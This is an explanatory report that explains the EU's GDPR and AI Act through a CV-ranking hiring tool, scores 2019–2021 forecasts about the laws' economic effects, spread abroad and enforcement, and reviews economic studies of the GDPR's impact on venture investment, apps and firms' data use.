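# Early forecasts about Europe's AI and data rules, scored against what happened

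## What were the forecasts about, and where do the laws stand now?

The European Union has two general laws on data and artificial intelligence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with information about people, and has applied since 25 May 2018. The AI Act governs the sale and use of artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties start in stages that now run to August 2028. Both laws are EU regulations, so they bind people and companies in every member state directly, without needing national parliaments to turn them into national law.

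Between about 2019 and 2021, when the GDPR was new and the AI Act was still a plan, officials, think tanks, academics, campaigners and company executives made many confident predictions about how the rules would affect European industry, whether other countries would copy them, and whether anyone would enforce them. To judge those predictions, readers need to know what the laws require and which parts have taken effect. This section illustrates both laws with one example, in which a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for jobs in its shops.

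### The GDPR

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes nearly everything the hiring tool reads. The supermarket chain decides why and how to use the data, which makes it the "controller" and gives it most of the responsibility. If the software company only handles the data on the chain's behalf, it is a "processor" with narrower duties.

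The chain needs one of six legal grounds for using the data. Consent is the best known, but a contract, a legal obligation or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the applicant's can also qualify. The chain must tell applicants what it collects and why, collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure and delete it when it is no longer needed for that purpose. If a leak puts people at risk, the chain has 72 hours to tell the authorities. Applicants can demand a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. If the tool rejected applicants with no human involved, the chain would have to qualify for one of a few exceptions and, in most cases, let applicants ask a human to reconsider.

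National data protection authorities, which are independent of their governments, enforce the GDPR. Under its "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases against that company. Many of the largest American technology companies have that base in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads a large share of the biggest cases. Other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, where all of them sit, settles any remaining disagreements.

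Article 83 caps fines for breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of lesser duties, such as record-keeping, the cap is €10 million or 2%. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore, in theory, be fined up to €4 billion for a single serious infringement. Early commentary often treated these maximums as typical fines.

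### How the AI Act sorts uses

The AI Act follows EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and lifts, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for, so the same software can have almost no obligations in one use and be heavily regulated in another.

Some uses are illegal outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine banned practices:

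- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live biometric identification by police in public places
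- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Several of these have exceptions. A version of the hiring tool meant to read applicants' emotions from their faces would fall under the ban on emotion recognition, which the Commission's guidelines extend to recruitment.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration. It can also be high-risk because it is one of certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, or a safety component of one.

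The hiring tool falls under Annex III. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance classes a tool that produces a "top 5 candidates" list as high-risk even where recruiters can override it, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. Systems that only schedule interviews or organise CVs into a searchable database are not high-risk, because they perform a "narrow procedural task". Software that applicants use to polish their own CVs falls outside the category altogether. The legal requirements therefore depend on what a hiring system does, and a forecast that treated a whole sector as high-risk overstated the reach of the rules.

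Systems at the next level down have only transparency duties. The law firm CMS gives the example of chatbots, which must disclose that users are dealing with an AI system. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial, and anyone publishing a deepfake must generally label it. Everything else, such as spam filters and AI in video games, is almost unregulated, though companies have a mild duty to support "AI literacy" among staff whatever the risk level of their systems.

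### Who has to do what

Under the Act's definitions, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page, the software company is the "provider" because it develops the tool, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain is the "deployer" because it uses the tool under its own authority. The chain would become a provider, with a provider's duties, if it resold the tool under its own brand or repurposed a general chatbot to rank applicants.

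The list of those duties is much longer. The software company must manage the tool's risks across its lifetime, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the tool suitably accurate and secure. The chain must follow the tool's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs, and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

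Before selling the hiring tool, the software company that provides it must complete a "conformity assessment" to show that the tool meets the requirements. The company does this assessment itself. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that currently require an outside assessment body. The company then signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

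A "harmonised standard" makes this easier. European standards bodies write such standards at the Commission's request, turning a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into tests and procedures. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Using a standard is voluntary, but without one the software company has to work out from the legal text alone what is good enough, and defend its answer later.

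National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the AI Act. Article 99 sets maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of the duties for high-risk systems. The cap is the higher of the two amounts, or the lower one for small firms.

### Separate duties for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can competently perform many distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Sorting by use does not work well for models with no fixed use, so lawmakers added separate duties for providers of these models during the negotiations that followed the 2021 proposal. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish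 a summary of the training content. The requirements are lighter for open-source models.

Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also test them, assess and reduce the serious risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which came out on 10 July 2025, according to the law firm Arendt.

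The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models instead of the national authorities. Its powers took effect a year after the duties did. Article 113, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, applied the general-purpose chapter from 2 August 2025 but delayed Article 101, the power to fine model providers, until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

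So if the hiring tool runs on another company's language model, three businesses have duties. The AI Office supervises the model's developer, and national authorities supervise the software company and the supermarket chain.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The original AI Act would have applied to the hiring tool from 2 August 2026. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) was still telling companies to expect that date, with the full roll-out a year later. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Commission published a package of amendments on 19 November 2025, and that the AI part became the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

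The main change is delay, which the European Union's legislators justified chiefly by the lateness of standards and national authorities. They postponed the rules for high-risk uses in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A supermarket chain could therefore keep using a 2027 version of the hiring tool for years without any high-risk duties, as long as nobody significantly redesigns it.

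The rest of the amendment is a mixture. It:

- added the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026;
- gave providers of generative systems already on the market until that same day to start marking their output;
- softened the AI literacy duty, from ensuring a sufficient level among staff to taking measures that support it;
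- extended several concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones;
- narrowed the definition of a safety component, and moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into machinery law;
- gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The Omnibus did not change Annex III, so hiring tools are still high-risk, and the core requirements for them are nearly unchanged. It postponed those requirements rather than repealing them, though for a company deciding what to build in 2026, the delay may feel much like a repeal.

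A separate proposal covers the GDPR. According to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026), two European Parliament committees had just published a draft report on that proposal, in which they backed simplification but sought to keep strong privacy safeguards.

The table lists the dates needed for scoring. Those from 2024 onward follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the Omnibus into account.

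| Date | Event | Consequence for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR starts to apply | The chain needs a legal ground for using applicants' data |
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes its White Paper on AI, a consultation document | None yet, but the paper proposes treating recruitment as high-risk in all cases |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | Recruitment is on the proposed high-risk list |
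| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | No duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the AI literacy duty apply | Emotion recognition becomes illegal, with narrow exceptions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | The developer of an underlying model must supply information about it |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply; the AI Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models | The original start of the high-risk duties, now postponed |
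| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban applies | None |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses are due | Provider and deployer duties start for new or redesigned versions |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products are due | None |

As of December 2026, no company has yet had to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the subject of most early predictions about cost.

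### What people disagreed about

The "Brussels Effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named it in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. It is *de facto* when companies apply the EU rule worldwide because running one version is cheaper than running two, and *de jure* when other countries write similar rules into their own law. If the software company were Californian and gave its American customers the same documentation and bias checks as its European ones, that would be the *de facto* form. Complying only for its European customers would not count, because the GDPR and the AI Act already bind foreign companies that serve the European market.

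The forecasts of 2019 to 2021 fall mostly into three disputes. On competitiveness, the Commission held that clear rules would create trust, which would bring investment and uptake, while industry groups and think tanks such as the Center for Data Innovation predicted heavy costs and a Europe further behind the United States and China. On spread abroad, Bradford and many EU officials expected the AI rules to spread as the GDPR seemed to be doing; doubters thought that Washington and Beijing would take their own approaches, or that companies would keep products out of Europe. On enforcement, officials pointed to the size of the fines and asked for patience, and the Irish regulator Helen Dixon defended the pace of her office's cases. The sharpest critics of enforcement were often people who wanted the GDPR to succeed, among them the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems and his organisation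 noyb, who complained that the big cases were not progressing. The three disputes did not divide people into the same camps, as Schrems's side expected too little enforcement, while those who forecast ruinous costs mostly assumed the rules would be enforced.

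## How can a loose policy forecast be scored fairly?

In August 2019 Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, attacked the idea, then popular in Brussels, that Europe could lead in AI by making it more ethical than anyone else's. Castro (2019) argued in *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics* that buyers care more about price and quality, that the United States and China had ethics policies too, and that European researchers had no lead in AI ethics. Castro concluded that Europe "will be left behind if it is not able to keep pace" where it matters.

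Nobody can judge whether Castro's forecast came true without first settling four things. "Europe" could mean the EU's member states, companies headquartered there, or everyone doing AI research on the continent, including the staff of American firms. The measure could be investment, research, leading models or everyday use. The forecast also needs a deadline, since Castro gave no date, and a resolution criterion, the observable fact that decides whether it came true.

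The choice of measure can determine whether a loose forecast counts as correct. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which country or union will have the second most citations* (2022), posed in May 2022, covered citations of high-impact AI papers. Its 45 participants ended up giving the EU a 59% chance, and the EU did come second. An official could cite that as proof that Europe had kept up, while someone counting the most capable models might conclude the opposite. The fairest measure is one the forecaster was using at the time. Castro could have used the Center for Data Innovation's own ranking of China, the EU and the United States, published that same month.

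A scorable version might read: "By the end of 2026, organisations based in the EU will produce a smaller share of the world's leading AI models than in 2019." Given an agreed list of models, anyone can check it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and others use a "clairvoyance test" for such wording, which requires that a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what it means (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that passes easily, which predicted that world population would grow 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000.

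Castro's "if" also makes his forecast hard to score. A Europe that cannot keep pace is behind by definition, so that half of the sentence could never be false. That leaves the headline's claim that a focus on ethics would put Europe behind. Castro's opponents were no more precise. The article quotes Andrus Ansip, a former Commission vice-president, as saying that ethical AI "can become a competitive advantage for Europe", and no outcome would contradict that because of the word "can". To be fair to both sides, a scorer should use the plainest reading a person would have given their words that year. If two plain readings lead to different verdicts, the claim cannot be scored.

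### Direction, size, timing and cause

A forecaster can be right about one part of a claim and wrong about another. Fortune (2019) reported in November that the Irish regulator Helen Dixon had long predicted no final decisions in her big GDPR cases before 2020. She was right. Her office announced the first, a €450,000 fine against Twitter, on 15 December 2020, according to Orrick's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines U.S. social networking company for violating GDPR* (2020). But her more specific plan, to issue a draft decision on WhatsApp during 2019, was already slipping when Fortune wrote.

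Fortune also reported that many people expected Irish fines to be substantially higher than the $57 million the French authority had imposed on Google. Twitter's fine in 2020 was about a hundredth of that, but those people hadn't said when they expected the larger fines, so that one fine could not show whether they were right about the size.

The hardest part of scoring a policy forecast is judging whether the policy caused the outcome. Suppose someone predicted that the GDPR would reduce investment in European start-ups, and investment fell. The forecaster got the direction right, but interest rates or a pandemic might have caused the fall. To attribute it to the GDPR, a scorer needs to know what would have happened without the rule (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe directly. Tetlock observes in "Quantifying the Unquantifiable", the opening chapter of his 2005 book *Expert Political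 Judgment* (reproduced by Barnes & Noble), that partisans use "hard-to-refute counterfactual claims" to protect their positions. A comparison with similar firms or countries not covered by the rule can help. Without one, a causal forecast can be scored no higher than "right in direction only".

### The verdicts and the types of reasoning

Two statements show how much forecasts can differ in precision. *Open data and AI*, published on the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, said that full enforcement of the AI Act would begin in August 2026. This can be checked, and it was wrong because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. noyb (2020) wrote that if the Irish authority accepted its own investigator's findings, Facebook "may" eventually be fined as much as €2.5 billion. Despite the precise-looking figure, this wording allows for any fine up to that amount, on any date, or none at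 all.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The event happened, with the size and date the forecaster gave, if any | Dixon: no final decisions in the big cases before 2020 |
| Right in direction only | Things moved the predicted way, but missed the size or date, or no evidence ties them to the rule | Invented: "fines will double in two years"; they rise by a tenth |
| Wrong | The date passed without the event, or the opposite happened | EU data portal: full enforcement from August 2026 |
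| Condition not met | The "if" never came about | Invented: "if the EU bans targeted advertising, newspapers will close"; it does not ban it |
| Not yet due | The date, or the duty in question, still lies ahead | Any forecast of what firms will actually spend on the high-risk duties |
| Cannot be scored | No observable fact would settle it | noyb: Facebook "may" face up to €2.5 billion |

If a forecaster gave no date, this report uses December 2026 as the deadline. That allows at least five years, which seems long enough for most claims about a law's effects, though it is harsh on forecasters who had decades in mind.

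A verdict doesn't show whether the forecaster reasoned well, so each claim also gets a label for the argument behind it. Most forecasts combine several arguments, and the label describes the one the forecaster relied on most.

- Reading of the legal text: the forecaster takes a provision and works out its consequences. Chivot and Castro (2019), in *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR to Remain Competitive*, reasoned that AI depends on data, so poor rules on data processing would reduce its benefits.
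- Argument from precedent: other countries copied the GDPR, so they will copy the AI Act.
- Argument from market size: the EU has too many customers for companies to abandon, so they will comply.
- Argument from enforcement capacity: the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in ICCL's *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC's Failure* (2021), pointed out that the Irish authority had decided only 2% of the EU-wide cases it led, and predicted that Ireland would become irrelevant as a technology hub.
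- Extrapolation of costs or trends: the forecaster multiplies the cost of compliance for one system by the expected number of systems.
- Official target stated as a forecast: when negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wrote that it "should apply from 2026".
- Assumption about the technology: every AI system has one identifiable use, so lawmakers can sort systems by use.

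### Forecasts that came with a probability

A forecast is much easier to score when the forecaster gives a probability. The usual method is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is that probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

In an invented example, three forecasters put the chance that "high-risk duties apply by the end of 2026" at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The duties did not apply, so o is 0 and the scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.09. A forecaster whose average score is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 0.5 every time, which always scores 0.25.

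Squaring the error encourages forecasters to announce the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first part depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating worsens the expected score. Someone who believes 0.3 but announces 0 to sound decisive expects a score of 0.30, against 0.21 for announcing 0.3. A single score still proves little, because the forecaster may have been lucky. With many forecasts, a scorer can also check calibration, meaning whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

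This formula can score hardly any of the claims about EU rules from 2019 to 2021, because they use "will" and "could" instead of numbers. "Will" can mean 99% to one writer and "more likely than not, and I want you to act" to another. A scorer who supplied the missing numbers afterwards would be scoring their own guesses. Treating every "will" as a probability of 1 would produce only scores of 0 and 1, which is the same as marking each claim right or wrong.

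Forecasting websites collected probabilities in those years, but seldom about EU policy. Only one question about the EU's AI law seems to have opened on the large platforms between 2019 and 2022. PhilippSchoenegger (2021) posted it on Metaculus as *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, and 55 people forecast a date. The crowd's last estimate was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual date of 21 May. The law had nearly passed by the time of that estimate, so its accuracy is not evidence of foresight in 2021.

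Questions about the United States were easier to find. In 2021, people on CSET-Foretell, a platform associated with Georgetown University, were forecasting US–China trade, visas and technology hiring. On Metaculus, the 109 participants in *Will facial recognition be banned in at least 3 more U.S. cities* put the chance of this happening in 2020 at 87%, and it did happen.

Questions on the AI Act became more common in 2023, which is after the period covered here, but their numbers are usable. In June of that year, 33 forecasters gave a 62% probability of yes on Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023). Parliament endorsed one within the two-week deadline, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.14. The crowd ended at 99% on *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), and the answer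 was yes. These questions covered legislative steps or the content of the text, not the law's effect on European industry.

Small differences in wording affected how even these questions were resolved. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) closed with "No" on 25 May 2024, four days after the date Metaculus used for the Act's passage. The Metaculus question was about adoption, while Good Judgment Open's was about publication in the Official Journal. The crowd gave a 25% chance to Metaculus' *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?*, and it resolved as yes, although the EU has no law that makes an AI system a legal person. The question presumably concerned a 2017 resolution in which Parliament asked the Commission to consider the idea.

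### What studies of expert forecasters found

The best-known evidence on expert forecasts comes from Tetlock's project, which ran for almost twenty years. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions. The presenter of WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* put the number at over 82,000, probably by separately counting the probability given to each of a question's three possible answers. In Collins's summary, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question was whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

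On average, the experts did only slightly better than if they had given each of the three possible answers a one-third probability. They did slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, and much worse than statistical models. They clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that people who cite the study tend to leave out. Years of experience and working in their own field made little difference to the experts' accuracy, but their style of thinking did matter. Tetlock called people who applied one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many smaller ones "foxes", and the foxes were more accurate. Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes shifted their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

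The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this undersells experts. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, published on Bet On It, he wrote that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". The ready-made answers helped the chimp by ruling out absurd guesses, such as growth of a million per cent. Tetlock has also objected to the popular version of the finding, writing with colleagues in 2023 that the project never showed experts to be no better than chance and had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years was futile.

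Later work is more encouraging. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed over 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Mellers and colleagues (2014) had randomly assigned participants to different forms of training and teamwork, and reported that combining psychology with statistical aggregation gave the best forecasts two years running.

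The 2023 study then scored 25-year forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than everyone else at predicting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They had no advantage in predicting which borders would change, at 0.097 against 0.092. The samples were tiny, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues acknowledged that the nuclear result might be a fluke, but their preferred explanation is that building a bomb requires a few well-defined steps, which specialists can check off, while borders change in too many ways.

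That may not carry over to EU law, because technical standards are a very different subject from nuclear weapons. If it does, specialists should be better at predicting whether a law will start on time than how it will affect an economy. The result for "more of the same" also suggests checking, for every verdict, whether a forecast of no change would have been right too. For example, someone could have predicted in 2019 that the United States would still be ahead of Europe in AI in 2026 without any theory of regulation, so a correct forecast is little evidence for the forecaster's theory.

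### Four traps

People remember predictions that came true strikingly or failed absurdly, and forget the rest. Gardner and Tetlock note that so many pundits make so many forecasts that a few are bound to be right. A collection of famous claims therefore can't show what share of all forecasts came true, and a type of reasoning may look good only because people forgot its dull failures. Using documents from the time, instead of later articles about who saw it coming, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

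Hindsight distorts both forecasters' memories and scorers' judgment. Many of Tetlock's experts later recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, so only the dated original forecast should be scored. Some also excused a miss as a near miss, and others said they had made "the right mistake" by being cautious. Collins points out that almost none of them extended the same excuse to a rival whose prediction failed to come true. A scorer who accepts "it nearly happened" from a critic of the AI Act must also accept it from a commissioner.

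Forecasts based on drafts can also go wrong because the draft changes. In January 2020, reporters obtained an unpublished Commission paper that floated a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places (Biometric Update, *EU considers 5-year facial recognition ban for public spaces*). The version the Commission published in February had no such ban (Statewatch, *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*). A prediction about how the ban would affect camera makers would be scored "condition not met", while a prediction that the Commission would propose the ban in that paper would be scored wrong. The same distinction applies to forecasts about the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which lawmakers changed heavily before adopting.

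If critics predict ruinous costs and lawmakers respond by cutting the duties, the costs never arrive, but it would be unfair to mark the critics wrong for persuading lawmakers. The verdict is "condition not met", or "not yet due" if lawmakers only postponed the duties. Whether the warning deserves credit for the change is a separate causal claim that needs evidence, such as a stated reason in the amending law. Otherwise, anyone could claim to have prevented whatever they predicted, and no warning would ever count as wrong. The main reason given for the Digital Omnibus was that standards and authorities were late, which supports people who had warned about preparation more than those who had warned about cost.

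## What did the GDPR do to firms and innovation?

Forecasts about the GDPR are easier to check than those about the AI Act, because the GDPR has applied since May 2018 and economists began measuring its effects within months. The boldest GDPR forecasts came from Castro's think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, and the European Commission contradicted most of them.

### What the two sides predicted

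Wallace and Castro (2018), in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, predicted that the GDPR would hold back AI in Europe and leave EU firms at a disadvantage against North American and Asian competitors. The paper was published two months before the law applied, so its forecast preceded any evidence of the law's effects, though this also places it slightly before the period this report covers.

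In May 2019 Chivot and Castro repeated the prediction and derived it from the legal text. Article 5 lets organisations collect data only for specified purposes and only as much as they need, but a company building a machine-learning system often can't tell in advance which data will prove useful. Article 22 gives people a right to human review, so a lender that automates its loan decisions must still employ people who can redo them. Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which even experts struggle to give for a neural network. Chivot and Castro expected these rules to lead many businesses to give up their more sophisticated systems. They wrote that without reform the EU would be at "a structural disadvantage in the global race to adopt AI". Their parent organisation, ITIF (2019), predicted in a summary that Europe would fall behind the United States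 and China unless the EU changed the law. The EU had not changed it by mid-2026, when Parliament was still working on a proposal, so the forecast's condition was met.

Chivot and Castro's argument was weak where it treated consent as a general requirement for using personal data, because consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds. The European Commission complained about the same misunderstanding in *Data protection rules as a trust-enabler in the EU and beyond* (2019) and blamed it partly on consultancies selling advice to small firms.

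In that document the Commission took the opposite view on innovation, writing that the GDPR "not only allows but encourages the development of new technologies", AI included. Its evidence was thin. It cited search engines that do not track users, which were gaining customers in some countries, and said more companies were advertising their respect for privacy. A year later, the Commission's *Two years of the GDPR* (2020) added that the law created a level playing field with foreign companies operating in the EU, and that compliance "will create trust" between businesses and consumers. It also said that data portability, the right to take one's data to a competitor, had the "potential" to help small firms enter markets.

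Many people outside the Commission expected the GDPR to hurt small firms instead. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and engineers over more customers, and people may consent more readily to a company they know. An opinion column in The Star, *Europe’s privacy rules hurt small firms, not tech giants* (2019), even claimed that the law had no effect on the tech giants.

### How economists separate the law's effect from everything else

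Most of the economists used a method called difference-in-differences to estimate what would have happened without the GDPR. They compared the change among firms subject to the law with the change among similar firms outside it, and attributed the difference to the law.

In an invented example, European start-ups closed 100 deals a month before the law and 115 afterwards, while American start-ups went from 200 to 260. American deals grew by 30%. At the same rate, European deals would have reached 130, so by this method the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 15 deals a month, or about 12%, even though European deals increased. Press reports that investment "fell" because of the GDPR usually refer to this kind of shortfall.

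The calculation assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the law. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. The calculation also assumes that the law did not affect the comparison group. If ten of the 260 American deals came from investors who would otherwise have backed European companies, American deals would have grown by only 25% without the law. Europe would then have reached 125 deals, and the true loss would be 10 deals, or 8%. The GDPR is hard to study this way because it also binds American companies with European customers.

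### Venture investment

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States using Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The data ended in September 2018, only four months after the law took effect.

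ITIF (2018) nevertheless announced in November that venture capital for EU technology firms had fallen by over 50% and that the study had "validated" the critics' prediction. (ITIF may have got this figure by multiplying the two declines, which gives about 50%.) In June 2019, Chivot and Castro used newer results from the same economists to argue in *What the Evidence Shows About the Impact of the GDPR* that the law was hurting start-ups. They added that it could cause up to about 30,000 job losses a year. That figure was the top of a range starting at 3,604, which Jia and colleagues had called a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

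The final version, published in 2021, covered January 2014 to April 2019. Monthly deals in the EU were 26.1% lower relative to the United States, and a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The shortfall was largest in the first six months. It was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30% for those up to three years old. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) also showed that European and American deals had followed similar trends before the EU adopted the law in 2016, and that part of the decline persisted in 2019.

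The larger effect on data-heavy ventures is good evidence that the GDPR was responsible, since there is no obvious reason a general European slowdown would have hit them harder. But deals for less data-related ventures fell too, by 15.5% in the version that Chivot and Castro cited, so some of the decline may have had other causes.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) later narrowed the finding in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, which separated deals by who led them. American investors led 20.6% fewer deals in the EU than the comparison implied, and the money in those deals fell by 13.2%. For EU investors, the declines were 13.0% and 4.5%, and neither was statistically significant. Deals that combined EU and American investors became about 37% more likely, mainly because Americans joined rounds led by EU investors.

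The best-supported harm is that American investors became warier of leading deals in Europe, a much smaller claim than a halving of venture capital. Some of them may have backed American start-ups instead, which would mean the comparison overstates the loss. All the data end in 2019, and the pandemic would make later years hard to interpret. The organisation Data Catalyst helped fund both the 2018 and 2025 papers.

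### Apps, websites and the large platforms

The most dramatic estimates concern smartphone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the long-run market, they estimated that the law cut consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by about a third.

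A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argued that the working paper probably overestimated the exits because it had no control group and lacked a key variable. If Google had removed old apps from its store that spring for unrelated reasons, the data would show the same exits. Such a removal would not by itself explain the drop in new apps, but without a control group the size of the law's effect remains uncertain, and so does the consumer-surplus figure.

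In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tested the forecast that large platforms would gain. Websites rely on outside vendors for advertising, audience measurement, hosting and social-media buttons, and a visitor's browser contacts those vendors directly. Throughout 2018, the economists visited more than 27,000 popular sites over a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded every vendor the browser contacted.

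One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Concentration in the vendor market had risen by 17%, because sites tended to keep Google and Facebook and drop smaller companies. By the end of the year both measures had returned to their old levels, except in advertising:

| | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
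| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

A return to the old level doesn't prove that the effect disappeared. Websites had been adding vendors for over a decade, so without the law they might have had more by December. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to test this, and they put more trust in the one-week figures. They also observed which vendors sites used, but not what the vendors charged. They published the final version in *Management Science* in October 2023. Peukert and colleagues also found higher concentration, with Google dominant.

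The Commission did get something right about this market. Sites' use of privacy-related vendors, such as those that manage consent notices, more than doubled.

### Data, computing and profits

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) comes closest to testing the mechanism that Chivot and Castro described. It uses monthly records from a large cloud-computing company, covering tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. One of the four researchers works at Microsoft Research. The paper compares EU firms that operated only at home with similar domestic firms in the United States, which keeps most companies subject to the GDPR out of the comparison group. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms were storing 25.7% less data and using 15.4% less computing, relative to the US firms.

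Data and computing turned out to be strong complements, so a firm short of data cannot easily make up for it with more computing. Firms behaved as if the GDPR had made data 22.4% more expensive on average. The estimated increase was 28.1% in software and 15.3% in manufacturing, and it was smaller for larger firms.

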